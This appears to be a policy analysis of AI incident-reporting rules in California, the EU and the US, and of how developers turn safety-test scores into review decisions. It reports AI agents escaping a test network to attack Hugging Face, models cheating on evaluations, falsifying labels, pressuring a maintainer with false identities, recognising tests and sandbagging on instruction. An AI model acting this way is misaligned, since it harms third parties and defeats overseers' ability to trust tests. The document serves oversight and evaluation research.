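Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, said it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the law's thresholds when it passed. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his broader bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach.

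### The European Union

A Commission spokesman confirmed on 23 July that OpenAI had notified the EU of its incident (Swissinfo, *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*). A week later, officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their incidents before the public learned of them (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). It is less clear that OpenAI was obliged to notify the EU. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the breach was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be.

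One obstacle is the Act's exemption for research, testing and development on models that are not yet on the market. Lawyers cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) say that the Act therefore doesn't cover testing. On that view, a company would not have to report a model's escape a week before its release, but might have to report the same escape a week after. The exemption fits OpenAI's unreleased model better than GPT-5.6 Sol, if OpenAI was already offering Sol in Europe. The exemption doesn't apply to testing "in real world conditions", but that phrase describes planned trials, and this incident was unplanned.

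The other obstacle is the definition of a serious incident. DLA Piper (2025) notes that many of its terms are undefined or vague. One example is "serious harm to property". The intrusion at Hugging Face involved more than 17,000 automated actions, but the Act does not specify how much damage to a company's servers is serious. The clause on fundamental rights could apply if the agents took customers' personal data, but it was still unclear whether they had when OpenAI made its disclosure.

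The Code of Practice is clearer. It covers serious cybersecurity breaches, and *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that OpenAI has signed it. So OpenAI had very likely committed to reporting the incident, while its duty to report under the Act was arguable and unsettled. Either way, the Commission could not have fined OpenAI in July, because its enforcement powers began on 2 August.

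Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the AI Office has since used those powers to send OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Constantin relays this report without independent confirmation.

OpenAI's handling of two other incidents shows how little guidance the definition gives. Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used a German wiki for software developers as a noticeboard. Outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. The Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had filed an incident report (Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*). In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, an article on a compliance trainer's website, Hennis (2026) finds that the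 wiki episode does not obviously match any of the four outcomes in Article 3(49). But a Commission spokesman told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

Companies have some reason to report when in doubt. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the Commission takes the same position in its reporting template, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Hennis also points out that the Act never mentions near misses, but the Code treats them as grounds for a company to reassess its own safety framework. A near miss can therefore trigger an internal review without triggering a report to the AI Office.

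### The federal definition

The breach easily fits the federal definition of a control incident. OpenAI had told its agents to hack, but not to leave the test network or attack another company. The agents defeated the network's isolation, which was a control that defined the scope of their task. OpenAI later found that it had inadvertently trained the models to cheat and to communicate with each other, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*. Their actions were still not "instructed", because nobody directed them. For Hugging Face, the breach was an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

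However, the definition did not exist until three months after the breach.

### A stress test on ten incidents

One breach can't show whether the rules have a general weakness. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, took a broader approach. They designed a set of criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, then worked through ten incidents and variations on them, asking at each step what evidence would have been available at the time. The eight criteria come in sequence:

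1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military use?
3. Did a model assist with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control? If so, escalate immediately, whether or not anyone has confirmed harm.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones in a set period? If so, assess them together.
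5. Is the harm of a recognised kind, and does it reach level 4 ("severe") on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

Each incident has one of three outcomes: "escalate", meaning that countries need to coordinate; "alert", meaning that they should share information or offer support; or "discard", meaning that no international response is needed.

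The legal rules put five of the ten incidents in the "escalate" category: a Chinese-linked espionage campaign that used Anthropic's coding tool, sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok, psychological harm among chatbot users, a group of Russian influence campaigns, and a Russian-linked network that planted propaganda for AI models to learn from. Two more were classed as "alert". In one, security researchers got into an exposed database of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes. In the other, an AI agent publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its code.

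The three discarded cases were a military targeting system, an alleged plot to use the poison ricin in which nobody had confirmed a role for AI, and a school shooting. The shooting bears directly on human review because OpenAI's internal systems had flagged the shooter's violent conversations, and the company allegedly did not alert the authorities before the attack. The criteria exclude it because AI did not help cause the shooting. Requiring causation is a sensible way to define an AI incident, but it means the framework cannot record a failure to act on a correct warning.

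The Hugging Face breach happened after the study. It would probably escalate at the third step, as a loss of developer control. This is uncertain because the agent that attacked the volunteer had also acted on its own, and that case ended in an alert.

This exercise tested the team's own framework, and its criticisms of EU and Californian law come from comparing the legal texts with the walkthroughs' results. The team chose the ten incidents, designed the criteria and decided how they applied, and it acknowledges that other assessors might decide differently. Much depends on judgement. For example, the deepfakes and the psychological harm escalated because the team rated each cluster as severe, although neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm under the scale's numerical descriptions. The test also cannot estimate the criteria's recall, because somebody had already found and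 documented all ten incidents. It is more useful for finding particular gaps in the rules. Gomez and colleagues describe four, which a reader can check against the law without relying on the sample.

### Four ways to miss an incident

If thieves copy a model's weights, the developer may detect the theft but will rarely see what they do with the copy, so a rule that applies only once someone is hurt depends on information the developer usually lacks. Gomez and colleagues would drop the harm requirement when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the danger and its results. They quote the California clause on stolen weights as including the words "property damage", but the enacted version omits them and is therefore narrower than the clause they criticise.

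Their model is the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations. A country must always notify the WHO of even a single case of smallpox, SARS or a new human influenza. This works well for smallpox, because the disease no longer circulates and a laboratory can confirm it. "Loss of control" has no laboratory test, so an always-notify list for AI would need much more precise entries. Theft of weights could go on such a list almost as it stands.

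**Judging incidents one at a time.** At its peak, Grok was producing about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. A single image might rate 2 or 3 on the severity scale, but Gomez and colleagues rate the images together at 4 to 5. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk refers to "a single incident" and has no rule for adding cases together. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) finds a similar gap in the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73. Its example is the espionage campaign, in which the attackers split their work into innocent-looking tasks that hid its purpose, and Claude carried them out.

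The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU's law on computer failures in the financial sector, handles this better. Its rules require a financial firm to combine incidents with the same root cause before deciding whether they are serious. A bank can do this because all its incidents are in its own records. AI developers can do the same with theirs, but if one flaw affects several companies' models, each company may see only a few minor cases. Sharing data between developers would not always solve this. Intelligence agencies, journalists and independent auditors uncovered the Russian campaigns, and Gomez and colleagues judge that even complete data from every developer would not have revealed the pattern.

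An engineer would find it hard to determine within 15 days whether an incident infringed "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". They would have to identify all those obligations, decide what would infringe each one, and look for signs of it in the company's data. The Commission's draft guidance narrows the task by limiting reports to significant interference with rights on a large scale, such as biometric identification that often misidentifies people from certain backgrounds (A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*). Companies would still have to decide what counts as a large scale.

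California's figures are easy to test but very high. Gomez and colleagues imagine a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm, which would fall well short of 50 casualties or $1 billion. DORA's numerical thresholds lie between these extremes. They include more than 10% of a firm's users or 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours of disruption, two or more EU countries affected, and costs above €100,000. A firm can start counting all of these on the first day, before it knows the cause. Gomez and Machado suggest in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, a summary of the research, that AI regulators define such measurable stand-ins for vague legal terms in advance.

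**Rules triggered by events are a poor fit for continuous harm.** OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, some 500,000 people, show signs of a possible mental health crisis such as psychosis or mania. This harm has no start date and no single incident to report. If its existence is enough to trigger a report, there will be one every week and people will stop paying attention, but if it never triggers one, the regulator won't hear about a problem of this scale.

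Gomez and colleagues propose a method borrowed from finance, which they call tolerance-based monitoring. Banks expect some fraud, so they track their losses against a normal level and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. For ChatGPT, the normal level might be 0.07% of users showing signs of a crisis each week, and the tolerance 0.10%. At the same number of users, reaching 0.10% would mean roughly 200,000 more such people each week, and the company would have to report it.

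This would take three steps. Developers would first have to agree on categories of harm, since OpenAI's "risk factors" and the "disempowerment potential" that Anthropic measures in Claude conversations overlap but are not the same. They would then have to measure these continuously instead of publishing occasional studies, as they do today. Only then could anyone set tolerances. Gomez and colleagues warn that developers will otherwise end up setting their own normal levels. Even with tolerances in place, the measured rate can rise because a company improved its detection software, although users are no worse off. Setting the normal level at 0.07% would also mean treating the first 500,000 people as acceptable, which a regulator may not want to do.

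### The case for narrow triggers

A spokesperson for California's emergency office defended the state's threshold by telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The number of incidents is a good practical argument for this position. Tom's Hardware, citing a September Axios report, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents involving the two companies' models. Many were failed attempts, and most had caused no real-world harm. If a state received 20,000 such reports in a year and each took an official two hours to read, the work would take 40,000 hours, or about 20 full-time staff. The office must review every report developers send, so it could not set the trivial ones aside.

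These incidents are unlikely to become less frequent soon. Under the new federal practices, operators should expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", as quoted in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. This is a problem for the FRONTIER Act, the pending federal bill. The bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) keeps California's figures in its definition of catastrophic risk, but three of its four triggers require no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. One is loss of control of a model. The post, whose writer is not a lawyer, interprets this as requiring a federal report within 72 hours of every escape from a test environment. The Hugging Face breach would certainly require a report, but so might an agent reaching one public web page by accident.

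Broader rules also cost companies money. In August OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, asked California to extend the law so that developers must monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the extra staff and technology could give established companies a "moat" against smaller competitors, though he added that the protections might be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

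These are good reasons not to require reports of minor escapes to a regulator, but weaker reasons to exclude the Hugging Face breach, since very few of those tens of thousands of incidents involved hundreds of agents attacking a company's live servers. DORA's approach suggests a threshold between minor escapes and a breach of that kind. For example, a rule could require a report when an agent gains unauthorised access to a third party's systems, and leave failed attempts to the developer's own reviewers.

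Another pending bill would cover some near misses. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) includes a trigger for serious harm to national security or public safety that was averted only by circumstances unrelated to the developer's safeguards, such as "the conduct of a third party". This might apply to a recent test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 runs, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. In one run, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source software project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and none of the developer's safeguards stopped the code, so the case meets the bill's condition about how the harm was averted. Whether the averted harm was serious enough depends on what the code would have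 done to the project's users, which somebody would have to work out even though the code was never accepted.

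## Safety-test results as triggers for review

Most reporting laws apply only after harm, so developers largely decide for themselves what to do after a failed safety test. The biggest developers have published frameworks that commit them to certain steps once a model becomes dangerous enough. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, most of these frameworks describe capability levels that would pose a severe risk, and developers compare their test results with those levels.

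Companies usually define a capability level in words rather than as a test score. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's High level in biology when it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. Companies cannot safely test this in full, so they use indicator tests, such as exam questions about laboratory work, and set a warning score for each. Their staff then judge from the scores whether the model has reached the level.

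### From a score to a decision

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels of capability. A High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model could open up new ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework* itself, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risks. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of internal leaders, reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

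OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the biology results for Astra, the model OpenAI released in September 2026. Astra refused many of the questions, so OpenAI also calculated what Astra would have scored if every refusal had been a correct answer.

| Indicator test | Questions | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
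| ProtocolQA (errors in published lab protocols) | 108 | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished protocols) | 156 | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

The thresholds are based on human experts' scores. The 80% threshold is the score of the experts' most common answers, and the other three are roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile scores. Using the adjusted scores, Astra is above the threshold on every test except ProtocolQA, and OpenAI treats it as High, which the company calls a precaution. OpenAI thinks two of the tests may have become too easy to be informative, and laboratory studies could still change the conclusion.

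A model counts as Critical in biology if it can help an expert develop a dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process without a human. Astra scored below the threshold on all four tests for this level, so OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. These thresholds are less firm than those in the table. OpenAI set three of the four partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and it describes all of them as preliminary.

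A developer that waits for a model to cross a capability threshold may respond too late, because models improve between tests. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework addressed this with "early warning evaluations", each with an "alert threshold" that flagged when a model might be getting close to a Critical Capability Level. The current version is 3.1 (*Frontier Safety Framework*, 2026). Google DeepMind's (2025) post accompanying the framework still describes early-warning evaluations as the core of the process, followed by a broader assessment and an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a further set of levels, called Tracked Capability Levels, in some domains.

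The margin should be wider when scores rise faster. On a set of 22 hacking challenges that OpenAI built, GPT-5.6 Sol solved one and Astra solved ten. An alert threshold of five, for example, would have given no warning before Astra reached ten.

Google's process also depends heavily on who makes the final decision. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new levels but calls the governance section thin, and finds the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders.

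Anthropic used to tie test results to fixed consequences. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each one required. The company promised to pause development if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. The new version dropped this promise, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

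Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, is organised around a safety roadmap and regular Risk Reports. In the first report, Anthropic assessed how much catastrophic risk its systems pose, given their capabilities and the company's safeguards. A test score is therefore one piece of evidence in a broader assessment. This helps because a single score is a poor measure of real danger, but it also leaves outsiders without a fixed threshold to check the company against. External review partly makes up for this because, since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report and must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers (Anthropic lists the change in its policy updates).

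### "Cannot rule out" and "meets"

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems and write working exploits for them. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

On the night of 6 August 2026, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI decided that it could not rule out that Astra met the threshold for critical cyber capabilities. It announced the decision the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent. On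 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra "meets" it.

The two findings have different burdens of proof. To find that a model meets a threshold, the developer needs evidence that the model has the capability. A developer can reach a "cannot rule out" finding just because the evidence against the capability is too weak. The second finding works as an early-warning margin, though not a numerical one, and in this case it brought the first safeguards forward by more than three weeks.

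However, a developer can rule out a capability only with a test hard enough for the model to fail. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into exploits, so that result cannot rule anything out. As models get perfect scores on more tests, "cannot rule out" will apply to nearly every new model, and reviewers will no longer be able to use the phrase to decide which models need attention first.

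The firm finding also took judgement. OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a browser and the core of an operating system, and were not allowed to give it ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the build lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the public version. It gained control of the operating system within 12 hours. These results are impressive, but it is not obvious that two targets count as "many" systems.

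An outside company, Irregular, also tested Astra and reported that it solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular "observed no successful attacks on fully hardened targets", which seems to contradict OpenAI's finding. Both can be true if Irregular used a stricter standard for "hardened", which the threshold does not define. Someone who read the threshold more strictly might also have left Astra at High. OpenAI had good reason to lean towards Critical, because wrongly choosing that rating would mainly have caused users some delays, while the opposite mistake could have put a powerful hacking tool on the market with too little protection.

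OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework during the same weeks (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)). It had also dissolved its Preparedness team and given the duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated news summary. A developer that changes a threshold while results are coming in can fit the threshold to them. OpenAI does not seem to have done this, since it gave the same two conditions on 7 August, 1 September and 3 September.

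Astra's release began on 3 September, two days after the firm finding. Under the framework, a Critical finding raises the standard for safeguards but does not prohibit release, and OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers and warned that the safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity (Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026)).

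In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped plans to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had released the previous model with its highest danger rating, but held this one back because of how it behaved. The two decisions are consistent because safeguards such as restricted access can limit what customers do with a capable model, but are less effective against a model that exceeds its limits on its own.

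OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it holds back models like GPT-6.1 Astra when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. The company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before it goes to customers. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The phrase "not reliably" could describe a model that broke its limits in one run out of ten or one out of a thousand, and the right response depends on the rate.

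### How many runs a pass mark needs

Suppose a developer decides that a model may leave its authorised scope in no more than 1% of runs. The developer tests the model 200 times and sees three failures, a rate of 1.5%, so the model appears to have failed the test.

With only three failures, though, chance has a large effect on the result. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 4.3%. If the true rate were 0.3%, only 2.5% of such tests would produce three or more failures, and if it were 4.3%, only 2.5% would produce three or fewer. Rates within this interval are reasonably compatible with the result, and they fall on both sides of the limit. A model with a true rate of exactly 1% would fail three or more times in about a third of such tests. The developer therefore can't say that the model meets the limit, or that it clearly breaks it.

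A clean result leaves doubt too. If a model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly

*p* ≈ 3/*n*,

which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 runs without a failure, a rate of just under 1% is still possible at the 95% level. Showing that a model fails less than once in 10,000 runs would take about 30,000 runs without a failure. If failures do occur, the developer needs more runs to show that the rate is below 1%: about 475 with one failure and about 775 with three.

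OpenAI's system card for Astra includes a result of this kind from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI gave the model difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where the internet seemed to be open by accident. In some runs, it told Astra more explicitly that the internet was off limits. Astra still attacked outside software projects in 2 of 500 samples from those runs, or 0.4%. The 95% interval reaches 1.4%, so Astra would not have clearly met a 1% limit even with the more explicit instruction.

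These calculations assume that the runs are independent. If 200 runs consist of 20 attempts at each of ten tasks, a model that fails a task once will probably fail it repeatedly, so the evidence is closer to ten observations than to 200. OpenAI describes a similar limitation of its "honeypot" test, which it based on the Hugging Face breach. The test included very hard hacking tasks and an easier planted target that was out of bounds. GPT-5.6 Sol substantially attacked the planted target 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that the test used only two planted services, so it is limited evidence about other situations, however often Astra passed.

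Small samples can make both the threshold and the score uncertain. The 36.4% threshold on TroubleshootingBench is the 80th percentile of 12 experts' scores, so it depends on the best two or three of them. Astra's adjusted score of 90% on tacit knowledge comes from only 60 questions. If these are treated as a sample of all the questions OpenAI could have asked, the score's 95% interval starts just below the 80% threshold.

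A developer can deal with most of this by deciding in advance what to do with an unclear result. It could release the model only if the whole interval is below the limit, for instance, and send the case to a reviewer or run more tests if the interval crosses it. Without such a rule, people who want to release the model will point to the lower end and people who don't will point to the upper end. (How to weigh the cost of a missed danger against that of a false alarm is a matter for the next section.)

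### How scoring moves a result across the line

More runs reduce sampling error but don't resolve disagreements about scoring. For example, Astra scored 63.33% on a 60-question test of tacit knowledge, which is 38 correct answers. The adjusted score of 90% is 54 correct answers, so OpenAI counted 16 refusals as correct. SecureBio, a nonprofit that separately tested Astra's knowledge of biology, leaves out refused questions, which would give 38 out of 44, or 86%, on this test.

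Astra is below the 80% threshold by one method and above it by the other two. The low figure is the least useful of the three as a trigger, because a model may refuse a question it can answer, and a user who gets around its training may obtain that answer. Counting every refusal as correct gives an upper bound, which a developer needs to rule a capability out. But that bound is a poor estimate of the model's knowledge, so OpenAI is right to publish both numbers.

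METR had a larger version of this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. It measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In June 2026 it published three figures for Sol, depending on how it treated attempts in which the model had cheated: 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours under another treatment, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR does not consider the figures robust. If a framework required a review at 40 hours, for example, the treatment of cheating alone would determine whether the model had to be reviewed.

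A model that fools the scorer hasn't shown whether it can do the task, though fooling the scorer may itself take considerable skill. For a capability threshold, it makes sense to report the whole range of estimates, from counting these runs as failures to counting them as successes, and to act on the high end if the developer wants to be cautious. The cheating should also count separately as a failure of behaviour, because a reviewer will want to know about it whatever the model's time horizon is.

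Some test scores don't measure what they were meant to. On one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI believes such recall may have inflated the perfect score, and it built a new version of the benchmark with flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. It is also retiring a biology test in which the model had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target. Exactly one always did, but the model wasn't told this. Some early versions of Astra worked it out from the label "single_true" left in the test environment. The released model scored 0%, although anyone who knew there was one right answer could score 20% by guessing. A reviewer who saw only that 0% was below the 30% threshold might be wrongly reassured.

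The wording of the instructions matters just as much. Astra attacked outside projects in 0.4% of samples when AISI stated the ban on internet access more clearly, but in 60 of 499 (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet. Astra would clearly meet any limit between about 2% and 9% under the first instructions and clearly exceed it under the second. Users often forget to state a restriction, so the 12% figure is probably the better guide to behavior in practice.

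### Models that recognise a test

A test result is useful only if the model would behave the same way outside the test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had Astra label data in a simulated research task. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the instructions explained the harm inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the rate under those instructions is about 0.015%.

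Apollo nevertheless concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. It had only three days for testing, and Astra often wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. Astra did this in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the highest setting. More runs would not have fixed this flaw.

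If a model recognises half of its tests and always behaves well when it does, only 150 of 300 clean runs provide evidence about how it behaves elsewhere. By the rule of three, the upper limit on its failure rate then doubles from 1% to 2%. Even 2% is optimistic, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

A model can also behave worse when it recognizes that it is being tested. AISI found that Astra frequently considered whether its environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If Astra attacks outside targets only when it knows they are fake, the 12% figure overstates the danger. But models from another developer had wrongly described real systems as simulated before acting outside their scope, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it uploaded a malicious package to a public repository. AISI did not yet know how much Astra's suspicion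 influenced its behavior, and was running further experiments.

The first of OpenAI's two replies to the concern is a more realistic test. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to coding agents and had Astra and Sol each redo the last step in a simulated workspace. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of Sol's as seriously misaligned. Astra voiced suspicion of being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, but did so far less often than in Apollo's tests. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had voiced suspicion, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags. This is decent evidence that Astra really does behave better than Sol in such work. But it depends on a monitor that reads the models' reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to include incriminating information.

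The other reply is a change of wording, which OpenAI made six days after the release. It added to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. OpenAI also writes that when a model reasons about how it will be graded, the result should be treated like one from a test the model saw in training. A developer that applies this reasoning cannot clear a model for passing a test the model recognised, but can still send it to review for failing one.

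OpenAI also found that Astra can deliberately underperform on a test without its monitors detecting it, if someone instructs it to. Nobody has shown that it does this without being instructed. The finding is still a reason to trust a low score on a dangerous-capability test less than a high one, since a model can hide an ability more easily than it can fake one.

### Reporting only the best result

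Suppose a dangerous model trips an alarm in 80% of independent test runs. If the developer runs the test once and reports the result, the model escapes 20% of the time. If the developer runs it five times and reports only the most favourable run, the model escapes whenever at least one of the five is clean. The chance of this is

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%.

The test is as good as before, and each reported result may be accurate, but the reader doesn't know about the other four runs. If the runs share a weakness, such as the same badly worded instructions, their results will tend to agree, and the figure will lie between 20% and 67%.

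Reviewing a model after every alarm would be an overcorrection. If a harmless model sets off the alarm in 2% of runs, five runs will produce at least one alarm about 10% of the time. The extra runs are useful as long as the developer reports all five. If reviewers then step in only at two or more alarms, they catch the dangerous model 99.3% of the time and review the harmless one only 0.4% of the time.

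Favourable selection can happen without anyone lying. A developer may rerun a test after fixing a bug, but look for bugs only when the result is bad. It may test several versions of a model at several reasoning settings and publish the figures for one. It may replace an old test with a new one for sound reasons, and thereby lose the comparison that would have looked worst.

Outsiders have little to check this against. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, complained that the framework said almost nothing about the tests themselves, so readers had to rely on the system cards OpenAI publishes with its models. These cards have become very detailed, and Astra's includes several unfavorable results, but the developer still chooses what to include. For the public section on safeguards, OpenAI summarized an internal report and left out details that could help attackers.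 Anthropic likewise redacted an entire appendix of its first Risk Report. Security is a legitimate reason to withhold some material, but readers can't tell whether a redaction protects the public or the company without an outside reviewer who has full access.

The AISI test shows how a missing comparison can change the impression a report gives. OpenAI's main message is that Astra is better aligned than Sol, and the card gives figures for both models on most tests of behaviour, but its summary of AISI's simulated attacks gives no figure for Sol. AISI published one on 28 September, 25 days after Astra's release. Astra completed a simulated attack in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3% with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), so the newer model did much worse on this test. OpenAI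 may not have had the comparison when it wrote the card, since AISI was still working on the tests.

The same difficulty affects OpenAI's latest proposal, for capability thresholds shared across the industry. On 30 November 2026, its leaders suggested that developers should demonstrate adequate safeguards before building models beyond an agreed limit (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). The first limit would focus on whether developers can still reliably monitor their models. OpenAI suggested comparing models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other tests.

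Perplexity gives a number, which the present capability levels do not. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The values OpenAI has published come from its own internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch. A company close to the limit could choose the text and model version that gave the most favourable value. To prevent this, an outside body would have to choose the text, keep it secret until the test and publish every result.

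## Risk scores and the choice of a cutoff

The developer in the gas-leak example used a cutoff of 0.6 for its risk score. Whether that is a good cutoff depends on how often cases with that score turn out to be real, how much time and money a review takes, and how much harm a review can prevent.

### How a score is built

The simplest score is a severity grade. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates the incidents in the AI Incident Database in 13 categories of harm, each with five levels from "Negligible" to "Catastrophic". It rates one incident at a time, so it does not capture harm that builds up across many events, such as lost jobs. Gomez and colleagues found that a scale of this kind also lacks a rule for adding categories together, so several grades of 3 do not add up to a 4.

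Grades help sort cases only if the cases spread across the scale, and often they don't. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) graded 96% of the autonomous vehicle incidents it covered as negligible or minor. A team with time to review a tenth of the incidents would run out of serious cases and have to choose the rest from many with the same grade.

Entries can also represent very different amounts of harm. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the same database for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 12 entries for 2025. Six concerned individual people, but a few described whole populations of users, so the 12 together represented somewhere between 10,000 and 110,000 conversations.

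A language model assigns the tracker's grades, an approach that TIME described as not yet fully validated. A high rate of agreement between a model and people can be misleading, because some of it can arise by chance. Two raters who each call 80% of dialogues harmful at random will agree on 68% of them. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared a language model's severity grades with two annotators' verdicts on 100 counselling dialogues, and they agreed on whether a dialogue was harmful 78% to 87% of the time. But Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.33 to 0.39, where 1 is perfect.

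Models also differ in how strict they are. *Rating the Raters* (2026) placed several models on a scale built from human ratings of hate speech. All of them flagged content more readily than the median human, and models from the same provider could be far apart on the scale. A company that switches graders therefore has to set its cutoff again.

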